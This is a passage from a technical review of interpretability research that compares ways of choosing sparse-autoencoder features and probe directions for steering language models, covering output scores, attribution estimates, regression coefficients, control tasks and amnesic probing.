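These differences also affect the comparison with other methods. Arad and colleagues say that in layer 20 the filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of the best method's performance. That figure matches the ratio to LoRA, but ReFT-r1 scored higher in that layer, and the filtered SAEs reach only 87% of its score. The filtered average also covers only concepts whose features pass the threshold, while the published averages cover every concept. The filter does not help with steering towards the excluded concepts.

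The benchmark partly addresses the objection that the evaluation is circular, because the judge rates whether the answer contains the labelled concept and does not count tokens from ℓ. Arad and colleagues did use those tokens to choose the steering factor, but they chose it on five instructions and used five others for scoring. An improvement from 0.293 to 0.546 under the same judge is good evidence that the output score found useful features in that layer. The evidence is weaker in layer 31, where the gain is small.

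### Later tests of the output score

Later work gives the output score mixed support. It beat choosing no features at all in one comparison across three models, added little in a second study and failed to help in a third. The table below shows the two studies that tested it as a way of selecting features under AxBench's own scoring:

| Study | Model and layer | No selection | Output score | Study's own method |
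|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B, layer 17 | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.140 | about 6% lower | 23% higher |

The first three rows come from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, who trained 90 SAEs of five designs. Selecting by output score raised the steering score by 71% to 80%. Their own measure, Δ Token Confidence, asks how much amplifying a feature changes the model's certainty about the next token. With the setting they used, it reduces to

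ΔC = log(p_before / p_after)

where each p is the probability of the model's top prediction. If the top prediction goes from 20% to 80%, ΔC is about −1.4. If it falls to 2%, ΔC is about 2.3. Wang and colleagues select features for which this value is far from zero in either direction.

The measure doesn't use the logit-lens list, so it can find features whose effects don't appear there. But it also gives a large value to a feature that merely scrambles the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues report that it beats the output score by 52.52% on average, but the averages in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% overall. The 52.52% figure may instead be an average of the percentage gains for individual SAEs.

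The comparison also favored their method. They formed groups of features of different sizes, some with only one to five features from each end of the ranking. They tested how well each group steered and kept the best one for each SAE, then used the output score to select the same number of features. Choosing a group by its steering results inflates those results even if the measure is no better, so the 30% is probably too high.

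Liu and colleagues found no benefit from the output score on 500 pairs of concepts and features. They had a language model judge from their agent's descriptions whether each feature would be good for steering. They compared this filter with filtering by output score at every level of strictness, from keeping all the pairs to keeping very few. Averaged over these levels, their filter scored 23.2% above no filter and 30.5% above the output score, which implies that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter.

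They stress that this doesn't disprove the original result, because they used a smaller model, another judge, other instructions and a different rule for choosing the steering factor. The rule matters a lot. When they applied Arad and colleagues' rule, which allowed factors up to 100, to their model, the average score was 0.105 instead of 0.140. In their runs, text quality declined above a factor of 2, and from 3 upwards the text was mostly repetition. An output score measured at a factor of 10 may therefore be a poor guide to how a feature behaves at strengths that leave the text readable.

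The two studies disagree about the same model, although they used different layers and SAEs. This is possibly because Wang and colleagues looked at small groups of features with extreme scores, while Liu and colleagues averaged over filters ranging from strict to very loose. The output score may be good at picking a few strong features but poor at ranking the rest. Liu and colleagues' agent filter also takes far more computation. The agent used about 758,000 language-model tokens on average to describe a feature, while an output score takes one or two short runs of the model.

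### Better labels as an alternative

A low AxBench score can mean that a feature has little effect or has a strong effect that doesn't match its label. The output score deals with the first problem. Jørgensen and Hansen worked on the second by labelling features with users' tags on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and predicted a tag if this share was above a threshold. They then matched features to tags by how well these predictions agreed with the real tags. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts, features with output scores of at least 0.001, and the 50 best remaining matches.

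The matched features were tested in layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B, with a steering strength chosen separately for each feature. In several cases, the features steered about as well as LoRA, although prompting was still better. The layer 17 result is a fairer test because the method was developed only on layer 32.

When they left out the output score, performance fell only modestly. Features chosen without it also steered better than random features, even with their original Neuronpedia labels. This conflicts with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations do little to predict which features steer well. How the activations are used seems to matter. A feature that is active on a large share of the tokens in posts about baseball, and on few elsewhere, may be a better candidate than one whose strongest activations fall on the word "baseball".

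Even with accurate labels, the benchmark misses some successes. Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a "cavalry" feature and asked the model to clarify the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat". The model began by explaining that the horse was ready to eat, and the judge gave the answer 0 for the concept. Amplifying a "training" feature filled another answer with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and that answer also got 0. Jørgensen and Hansen had little success steering Llama-3.1-8B with the Llama Scope SAEs, so their results may not carry over to other models.

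Choosing a group of features raises similar problems. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied steering with many features at once, chosen by how differently they activate on examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour. Adding more features stopped helping after a point and sometimes made steering worse. Replacing the lower half of a top-100 list with random lower-ranked features sometimes improved the results, but the best of 32 random attempts could do this by luck. They then included features whose decoder vectors were similar to those of the top-ranked features. Across two models and three tasks, the gains in success rate ranged from almost nothing to 4.5 percentage points, and most were below two points. They did not compare their method with the output score.

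### How strongly a feature needs steering

A feature that passes the output-score test may still need very strong steering to change the model's behaviour. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) searched for features related to refusing harmful requests. They began with 300 features that were more active on such requests than on neutral text, and used a version of the output score to discard those with little effect. For each remaining feature, they tried steering coefficients from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the smallest one that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

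In layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 12 of the 100 features tested never reached this level, and neither did 46 of 100 in layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 300 features passed the output test and all eventually raised refusals, so the test did not distinguish between them. Khan and colleagues did not compare these results with steering along random directions, and many kinds of disturbance might make a model refuse more often.

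They found that the required steering strength depends partly on a feature's neighbours in the SAE. Steering along one decoder vector also moves the model along similar ones. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding 10 units of the first moves the model 6 units in the direction of the second. If the neighbours also promote refusal, less steering should be enough. For each feature, they averaged the cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours and compared this with the strength the feature needed. Features with closer neighbours tended to need less steering, with a rank correlation of −0.29 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was weaker in Llama, at about −0.2, and disappeared in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B.

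These correlations can help researchers choose which features to try first, but they don't show how strongly to steer each one. A regression on the neighbour measures explained almost none of the variation in the required coefficient. Khan and colleagues attribute this partly to testing only eight values. Their keyword-based refusal detector caught only 57.5% of refusals, so many features may need less steering than the results suggest.

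## Attribution scores compared with interventions

Computing output scores requires a separate run of the model for each feature. Attribution uses calculus to estimate the effects of all the features on a prompt at once. The software runs the model forward, takes an output such as the logit of "hair", and works backward through the layers to find how quickly that logit would change with each feature's activation. The attribution of feature *i* is

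A_i = z_i · ∂ℓ/∂z_i

where z_i is the activation and ℓ is the chosen logit. The second factor, the gradient, is the change in the logit per unit of activation. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much the logit would fall if the researcher ablated the feature. Node influence, the baseline in the swapping experiments, combines estimates of this kind along all the paths from a feature to the output.

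A feature that is off has an attribution of zero, even if turning it on would greatly change the output. The gradient by itself is therefore the useful number for steering.

### When the estimate is right and when it fails

In the earlier example, the "hair" feature has an activation of 3 and adds 0.8 to the logit of "hair" per unit. The gradient is therefore 0.8, and the attribution is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4. Ablating the feature lowers the logit by the same amount. The estimate is exact because the logit is linear in the activation.

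Unlike the logit lens, the gradient includes the feature's effect through later layers. If a later neuron takes the feature as input and adds another 0.3 per unit, the gradient is 1.1 and the attribution is 3.3, while the logit lens still gives 2.4.

Now suppose the feature works only through a later neuron that saturates. The neuron adds 2.4 to the logit as the feature's activation rises from 0 to 1, and nothing more beyond that. At an activation of 3, a small change in the feature doesn't affect the logit, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero. But ablating the feature still lowers the logit by 2.4.

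A backup feature causes the opposite error. Suppose the "hair" feature again adds 0.8 to the logit per unit, and a backup stays off until the "hair" feature falls below 2.1. The backup then gains one unit for every unit the "hair" feature loses, and also adds 0.8 per unit. At an activation of 3, the backup doesn't affect the gradient, so the attribution is 2.4. Ablation brings the backup up to 2.1, which restores 1.68, so the logit falls by only 0.72.

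Integrated gradients, a slower method, fixes both errors by averaging the gradient over activations between zero and the actual value. In the saturated case, the gradient is 2.4 over a third of that range and zero over the rest, so the average is 0.8 and the attribution is 3 × 0.8, or 2.4. In the backup case, the attribution is 0.72.

In practice, a few sample points give only a rough average. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used ten backward passes for integrated gradients and got better results from RelP, which needs only one. RelP fixes the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's response at their values on the prompt, then takes the gradient of the simpler model that remains. About 200 MLP neurons found with RelP were enough to account for almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's preference for verbs that agree with their subject when the researchers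 set the other neurons to their average values. RelP still can't detect a backup that activates only after a deletion.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of a gradient estimate into two parts:

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change to the activations, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes with the activations. One more backward pass gives the first part of the error. Dividing its size by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score. If the estimate is 2.4 and the first part of the error is 0.24, the score is 0.1 and the estimate is probably good. If the score is near 1, the error could be as large as the estimate.

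Most of this error comes from the rest of the network rather than from the component itself. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. When they corrected the estimates with the component's own curvature, the errors exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction. Using the whole network's curvature in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

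The reliability score can't detect every failure. In the saturated example, the logit is constant around an activation of 3, so the estimate and the curvature are both zero and the score is undefined.

### What discovery scores and regressions estimate

Many researchers choose features without gradients, by looking for ones whose activations vary with a behaviour on ordinary prompts, and then use them for steering or ablation. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared three quantities to examine when this is justified.

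A discovery score measures how strongly a feature's activation is associated with the behaviour. Examples include correlations, rank tests and the Cohen's d that Ma and colleagues used to find candidate reasoning features. The main example is FDFI, a statistical method that tries to account for features that vary together. These scores can rank features but don't predict how much an intervention will change the output.

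A regression coefficient does make such a prediction. For one feature, it is

β = cov(s, Y) / var(s)

where s is the residual stream at the last token projected onto the feature's decoder vector, and Y is the log-probability of the correct answer. If β is 0.5, Y tends to be 0.5 higher on prompts where s is one unit higher. Someone who reads β causally would expect that steering the feature up by one unit also raises Y by 0.5.

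Attribution estimates what the intervention does:

α = average over prompts of Δ · ∇F

Here Δ is the vector the intervention adds to the residual stream, and ∇F is the gradient of the log-probability. For an ablation, Δ points opposite to the decoder vector, so α is negative when the feature supports the answer.

One of the paper's examples shows how β and α can differ. Two activations are always equal, but only the second affects the output. Regressing the output on the first activation gives a β of 1, because the two rise together. But steering the first activation doesn't change the second, so the output stays the same and α is 0. The same could happen in a language model if a feature that detects "Turkey" always fires with another feature that makes the model say "Turkish".

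### What the theorem requires

The main theorem splits the gap between the regression's prediction and the attribution into three terms:

- The first term is the difference between the slope of a line fitted across prompts and the model's average local slope. It disappears if the output is a linear function of the activations.
- The second comes from activations that vary with s but that the intervention leaves alone, as in the example with two equal activations.
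- The third arises when the size of the intervention varies with the model's sensitivity to it. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount, but it can matter for ablation, which removes more where the feature is more active.

The split is exact if the rest of the model is a smooth function of the activations and the intervention adds a vector to the residual stream while leaving the SAE's reconstruction error in place. The averages and variances must also be finite, and s must vary between prompts. Y must come from the model's own output, apart from random noise, so the split doesn't apply to a regression on whether a human likes the answer. The activations don't have to follow a normal distribution.

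Observations alone cannot always determine the effect of steering. Suppose we have only two prompts and steer in a direction perpendicular to the difference between their activations. Many functions give the same outputs on both prompts but have different slopes in that direction, so no statistic computed from the two prompts can determine the effect. The same holds for more prompts whenever the average intervention lies outside the span of the differences between their activations.

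Guo and colleagues found this in their tests, where over 99.9% of the typical steering vector lay outside the observed directions. But that figure largely reflects how they grouped the prompts. No group had more than 11 prompts, which can differ in at most ten directions, while the activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. With enough varied prompts, the observations could span every direction and this result would no longer apply, but the regression could still be wrong for the reasons in the theorem.

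### Testing the predictions by steering and ablation

Guo and colleagues used one SAE at one layer in each of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their 11 tasks include naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, and adding and subtracting numbers. They chose features on 7,063 prompts and tested the predictions on another 1,755. They compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length, because otherwise a regression would mostly have compared different answers.

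For the main steering test, they took the ten features with the largest coefficients in each task, which gave 380 pairs of a feature and a task. They steered each feature up and down by a quarter of the standard deviation of s and measured the change in log-probability per unit. They also ablated features that FDFI had selected, one at a time:

| Model | Coefficient relative to steering effect | Coefficient has the wrong sign | Ablation: gradient has the right sign | Ablation: regression has the right sign |
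|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 132 times | 50% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 272 times | 43% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 400 times | 21% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 298 times | 40% | 97% | 35% |

At the median, the coefficients were about 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effects. Attribution scores had the right sign for all 380 pairs, and their median size was within 0.1% of the measured effect.

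The steering behind this near-perfect agreement was so weak that it typically changed the answer's probability by less than a thousandth of its value. At that scale, comparing attribution with steering mainly checks that the software computed the gradient correctly.

The size of the gap also depends on how the features were chosen. Since var(s) is in the denominator of β, choosing the features with the largest coefficients favours those for which s hardly varies. For features that FDFI selected, the coefficients were 22 to 36 times as large as the attributions, which is still a serious error.

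The wrong signs are weaker evidence, because many of the coefficients are too uncertain for their signs to be reliable. In a simulation where the true coefficient equalled the attribution, noise alone gave opposite signs in nearly half of the pairs. Among the 80 pairs where the attribution and the coefficient were both clearly different from zero, 22 had opposite signs.

The ablation results are a better test of attribution because ablation removes a feature entirely. The gradient predictions had the right sign more than 90% of the time in every model. They were less reliable about the size of the effects in the Gemma models, where their correlation with the measured effects was about 0.6, compared with over 0.94 in the other two models.

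The regression predicts signs less accurately than chance because it uses only the last token. If a feature fires earlier in the prompt but not at the end, the regression predicts no effect, which counts as a wrong sign. When Guo and colleagues averaged the projections over all positions instead, this problem nearly disappeared, but the predicted signs still differed from the attribution signs in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model.

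### Stronger steering and the choice of features

Attribution becomes less accurate as steering gets stronger. When Guo and colleagues steered FDFI-selected features by each feature's highest observed activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of pairs. At five times that activation, it was off by that much for 65% to 74% of pairs. Many of the steering experiments in earlier sections used strengths in this range or above it. For example, the output score uses a steering factor of 10, though on a slightly different scale.

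This also limits the use of attribution for choosing which feature to steer. The next table shows in how many of the 28 combinations of model and task each score identified the feature with the largest steering effect per unit. Random choice would be right in about 3.3 of them.

| Steering strength | FDFI score | Regression coefficient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of s | 4 | 2 | 28 |
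| One maximum activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Five maximum activations | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The FDFI score and the coefficient do about as well as chance at every steering strength. Attribution does very well when steering is weak and is still useful at a strength of one maximum activation, but it is only slightly better than chance at five.

In an ablation test, Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten features by different rules and deleted each set on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution changed the answer's log-probability more than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or coefficients in all 28 combinations. They also had a larger effect than the FDFI sets in 23 of the 28, but this advantage was not statistically clear, and FDFI did better on average in Gemma-2-2B.

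The attribution rule had an advantage in this comparison because it searched for the set of features with the largest total estimated effect, which favoured features that push the answer in the same direction. The other rules ranked features individually, so the effects of the features they chose could cancel out.

In one example from Gemma-2-9B, a feature with a high discovery score had little effect on the output. The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first for this task raised the probability only to 35.3%, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The first ablation removed a vector four times as long, but the model was hardly sensitive to changes in that direction. Attribution predicted both effects well. Guo and colleagues chose this case using a rule that required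 attribution to do better, so it only illustrates the difference.

### Dependence on the output and the prompt

An attribution also depends on how the researcher measures the output. In the "hair" and "dress" example, attribution correctly predicts that ablation lowers the logit of "hair" by 2.4. If the researcher measures the log-probability instead, the gradient predicts a fall of about 0.65, but the actual fall is 1.31, because the softmax makes the log-probability a nonlinear function of the logits. On a prompt where the model gives "hair" a probability near 1, the attribution to the log-probability would be close to zero.

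Many researchers compute attribution scores for the difference between two logits, such as those of "is" and "are". A feature that raises both logits by 2 then has an attribution of zero. This is sensible for studying how the model chooses between singular and plural, but misleading for studying why it writes a verb at all.

A feature's attribution also differs between prompts. Goel and colleagues' second "green" feature would probably have a low attribution when the question is about grass and a high one when it is about colour codes. Averaging attributions over prompts can help, but multiplying the average activation by the average gradient underestimates the effect of a feature that is active only on prompts where the model is sensitive to it. In Guo and colleagues' ablation tests, the part that this shortcut misses was larger than the part it captures for 17% to 52% of pairs.

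Even correctly averaged attributions are estimates, and a regression can occasionally be more accurate. In one of their small examples, an activation x is either 0 or 2, the output is x²/4, and the intervention sets x to zero. The average attribution is −1, and the regression predicts −½. The actual change is 0 when x is 0 and −1 when x is 2, so it averages −½.

### Attribution and contribution profiles

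Researchers can also apply gradients to the input side by treating the feature's activation as the output. Each input token then gets a score for how much it contributed to that activation, and these scores form the feature's attribution profile. The feature's contribution profile lists how much the feature raises or lowers the logit of each candidate next token. Together, the two profiles describe the feature's input and output roles on a set of prompts.

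An attribution profile estimates how much each word contributed to a feature's activation, so it can be very different from a list of the tokens where the feature fires most strongly. Suppose a feature has its highest activation, 6, on "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". If tracing the activation backward attributes 3.5 to "capital", 2 to "Dallas" and 0.5 to "is", the feature depends mostly on the prompt being about a capital. Another feature with the same peak could get nearly all its activation from "is".

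The contribution profile can distinguish features that have the same attribution profile. For example, two features might both depend on "capital" and "Dallas", but one raises the logit of "Austin" and the other lowers it.

Researchers have used both profiles to sort MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into 64 groups, and a language model described each group. On the Dallas question, the model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing a group described as promoting the first word of capital cities changed the top answer to "Texas". Zeroing a group described as suppressing southern capitals raised the probability of "Austin" to 98.4%. Zeroing most other groups one at a time had little effect on the top answer, so a group with a plausible pair of profiles may not matter much on a given prompt.

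The researchers also compared the automatic descriptions with those of a human expert who saw the same examples. They scored each description by how well another language model could use it to predict the profile. The automatic descriptions did about as well as the expert's on the input side and much better on the output side. Part of that advantage might come from scoring with a language model, which may predict better from another model's wording.

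Tracing inputs has the same weaknesses as tracing outputs. If a text mentions Dallas twice and either mention is enough to saturate the feature, a small change to one doesn't change the feature's activation, and both can get scores near zero. A researcher would have to remove both mentions to see that the feature depends on them. In the later layers of Llama, most of the input attribution falls on the beginning-of-text marker, which the researchers leave out of the profiles because it carries little information about the prompt's content.

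## Information a probe can read and information the model uses

A researcher can test whether a model represents a property, such as whether a word is a noun, by training a probe instead of searching for an existing feature. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the property from the model's internal activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so it reads along a direction, much as a feature's encoder vector does.

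Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on model activations to recognise how two entities in a sentence are related, such as parent and child. With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, the best probes were right about 90% of the time. The activations therefore contain information about the relation, but the model may not use it to choose its next word. Popovič and Färber similarly note that tracing a probe's prediction back to particular attention heads explains the probe's decision rather than the model's computation.

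A model's activations can contain information only because it follows from other information they encode. For example, any vector that identifies a word also determines its usual part of speech, so a probe could learn to label nouns even if the model never treats nouns differently from verbs.

Accuracy also depends on where the researcher puts the threshold between "yes" and "no". Many studies therefore report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. If two examples with the property score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.1, the example with the property scores higher in three of the four pairings between the groups, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance level is 0.5, and perfect separation is 1.

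### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always be tagged as a past-tense verb. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only memorise them. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

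A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any labelling of the words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

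Measuring selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points, compared with 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer only because it makes each word easier to identify.

Later researchers questioned the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is an unnatural exercise in memorisation, because it always gives "love" the same tag, while in real text the word can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.5% on random tags, making it look the least selective probe tested, although another test in the paper suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description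 Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which also accounts for the effort needed to learn them.

Control tasks are still in use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC is higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

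A selective probe is better evidence that the activations encode the property, but this still doesn't test whether the model uses it.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions changed. They studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts words from the text on both sides. To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier to predict it, deleted the directions the classifier used, and repeated this until a new classifier could do little better than always guessing the most common label.

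This procedure can delete hundreds of directions, which might damage the model whatever they represent. As a control, Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
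| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read phrase boundaries from BERT with over 80% accuracy, but deleting this information didn't make its predictions any worse. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion, though they tested only six properties, which is too few to rule one out.

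The damage also grows with the number of directions deleted. BERT's vectors have only 768 entries, so deleting 738 directions leaves very little information of any kind. The result for grammatical dependency is weak evidence that BERT uses this property, because random deletion was almost as harmful.

These figures come from a setting where BERT can see the word it has to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, BERT's accuracy was about 57% before any deletion. Deleting information about the ends of phrases lowered it by 1.5 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.4. A property that seems unused in one setting may have a small effect in another.

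In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original removal method, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of them. They then tried mean projection, which deletes, for each class, the direction given by the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the others. Deleting the 41 directions for grammatical dependency reduced word accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while deleting 41 random directions left it at 94.0%. This supports the claim that BERT uses information about dependencies, but the effect is much smaller than the original experiment suggested.

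Mean projection deletes the directions that separate the class averages, while the original method deletes the directions its classifiers use to tell the classes apart. These two sets of directions can differ even for the same data.

### Why the best direction for reading can be a poor one for steering

Suppose an activation has two entries, x and y, that average (0, 0) on texts without a concept and (2, 0) on texts with it. Within each group, both entries have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so when x is high by chance, y is usually high too.

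A probe that reads only x gets an AUROC of about 0.92 if the variation follows a normal distribution. A better probe uses y to correct for the noise that the two entries share. The best linear probe is

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the two averages, here (2, 0), and Σ is the covariance matrix within each group. This gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8), so the probe computes x − 0.8y. The averages are still 2 apart on this score, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6, which raises the AUROC to about 0.99. For example, a text at (1.5, 1.5) looks as if it contains the concept if we read only x, since 1.5 is above the midpoint of 1. Its corrected score is only 0.3, which correctly suggests that x is high because of noise.

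Suppose we want to add the concept, and the later layers use only x to detect it. Adding (2, 0) moves the average text without the concept to the average text with it. A push of the same length along the probe's direction adds about (1.56, −1.25), so it has only 78% of the effect on x and also lowers y, which the model may use for something else. The two directions differ only because the correlation changes the best direction for reading the concept but not the mean difference.

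Which direction steers better depends on how the model reads the concept, so researchers can't tell from the activations alone. If the later layers compute x − 0.8y, a push along the probe's direction changes their result by 2.56, compared with 2 for a push along the mean difference. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the mean difference is the safest choice when researchers don't know how the model reads the concept, because it is the only direction guaranteed to push every suitable linear reader the right way.

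An SAE feature can represent both directions because it has separate encoder and decoder vectors. In this example, an ideal encoder would point along (1, −0.8) and an ideal decoder along (1, 0), with a cosine similarity of 0.78. This is close to the average that Liu and Deng measured in Gemma-2-9B, though the encoder and decoder vectors there may differ for other reasons.

### Probes as steering directions in language models

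Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the best linear probe and the mean difference:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A larger λ weakens the correction for correlated noise. In the two-dimensional example, a λ of 1 gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.4), and a λ of 10 gives roughly (1, −0.07), which is almost the mean difference. The experiments steered three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, towards truthful answers or positive sentiment. All directions were compared at strengths that had the same average effect on predictions for neutral text, so that none would do better just because it disturbed the model more.

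The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the range of best steering directions was at least as close to the mean difference as the range of best probes was.

How well the best probe worked for steering depended on the concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, and a direction between them was 27% to 56% more effective than the mean difference. That advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering.

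A probe can be much worse for steering if its training doesn't limit large weights. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain this by splitting the activations into uncorrelated directions. The probe's weight on each direction is

weight = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, and another has a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe relies mainly on a direction that hardly varies. If λ/n is 0.01, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.1.

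Emneby and colleagues trained probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations. In the activation for one person, they then replaced the component along the probe's direction with the component from someone born in another decade. If the model uses this direction, its prediction should move towards the other person's decade. With the unpenalised probe, the squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a penalised probe, it fell to 7.1.

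The unpenalised probe had read birth years more accurately, but some of that accuracy was probably overfitting. It had 4,096 weights, and Emneby and colleagues trained it on only 8,000 examples and tested it on the same ones. Overfitting can't explain a similar result in a small transformer, where they used every possible input sequence of up to eight tokens. The unpenalised probe was again more accurate, but intervening with it gave about 100 times as much error as intervening with the penalised probe.

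A direction can predict a behaviour significantly better than chance even if ablating it doesn't change the behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports ablating three directions associated with a model flipping its answer. Ablating the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, although the 0.632 direction predicted it significantly better than chance. Ablating the direction with a score of 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are too few to establish a threshold for probe scores.

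### Detection and intervention across 15 tasks

*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, using features built for chosen concepts in ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Its 15 tasks include gendered pronouns, the country a city is in, and recalling a stored value, as in "k1 = red; k2 = blue; k1 =".

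The detection score is the lowest of up to four numbers, so strong results on some tests can't offset a serious weakness on another. Two of the numbers are AUROCs, which measure how well the feature separates the concept from neutral text and from its most easily confused rival, such as another country if the concept is a country. The other two are specificities, the shares of neutral and rival examples that the feature correctly rejects at a fixed threshold.

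The intervention score is the average of the rise in the target word's probability when the researchers strengthen the feature and the fall when they push it the other way. If the probability of "she" rises by 30 percentage points in the first case and falls by 10 in the second, the score is 0.20. Drechsel and Herbold limited the strength so that general language modelling scores fell by no more than 1%.

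The researchers built features from three kinds of signal: activations, gradients with respect to activations, and gradients with respect to the model's weights. Earlier methods differed both in their signal and in how they turned it into a feature, so comparing them directly couldn't show which choice mattered. The signals also differ in when they can be used to distinguish two options. If a sentence could continue with "he" or "she", the activations are the same in both cases until the pronoun is in the text, which is too late to influence the choice. Gradients can distinguish the options before the pronoun appears because they measure how changing the activations or weights would affect the probability of each option.

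For each signal, one way to build a feature was to average the differences between the two options. The next table compares these averages with an ordinary logistic probe in Qwen-3.5-2B, with all scores multiplied by 100:

| Direction | Gender: detection | Gender: intervention | Country: detection | Country: intervention | Stored value: detection | Stored value: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
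| Logistic probe | 100.0 | 0.9 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 100.0 | 4.4 |
| Mean difference, activations | 100.0 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 8.0 | 99.8 | 12.1 |
| Mean difference, activation gradients | 88.7 | 23.4 | 82.0 | 17.4 | 97.5 | 32.3 |
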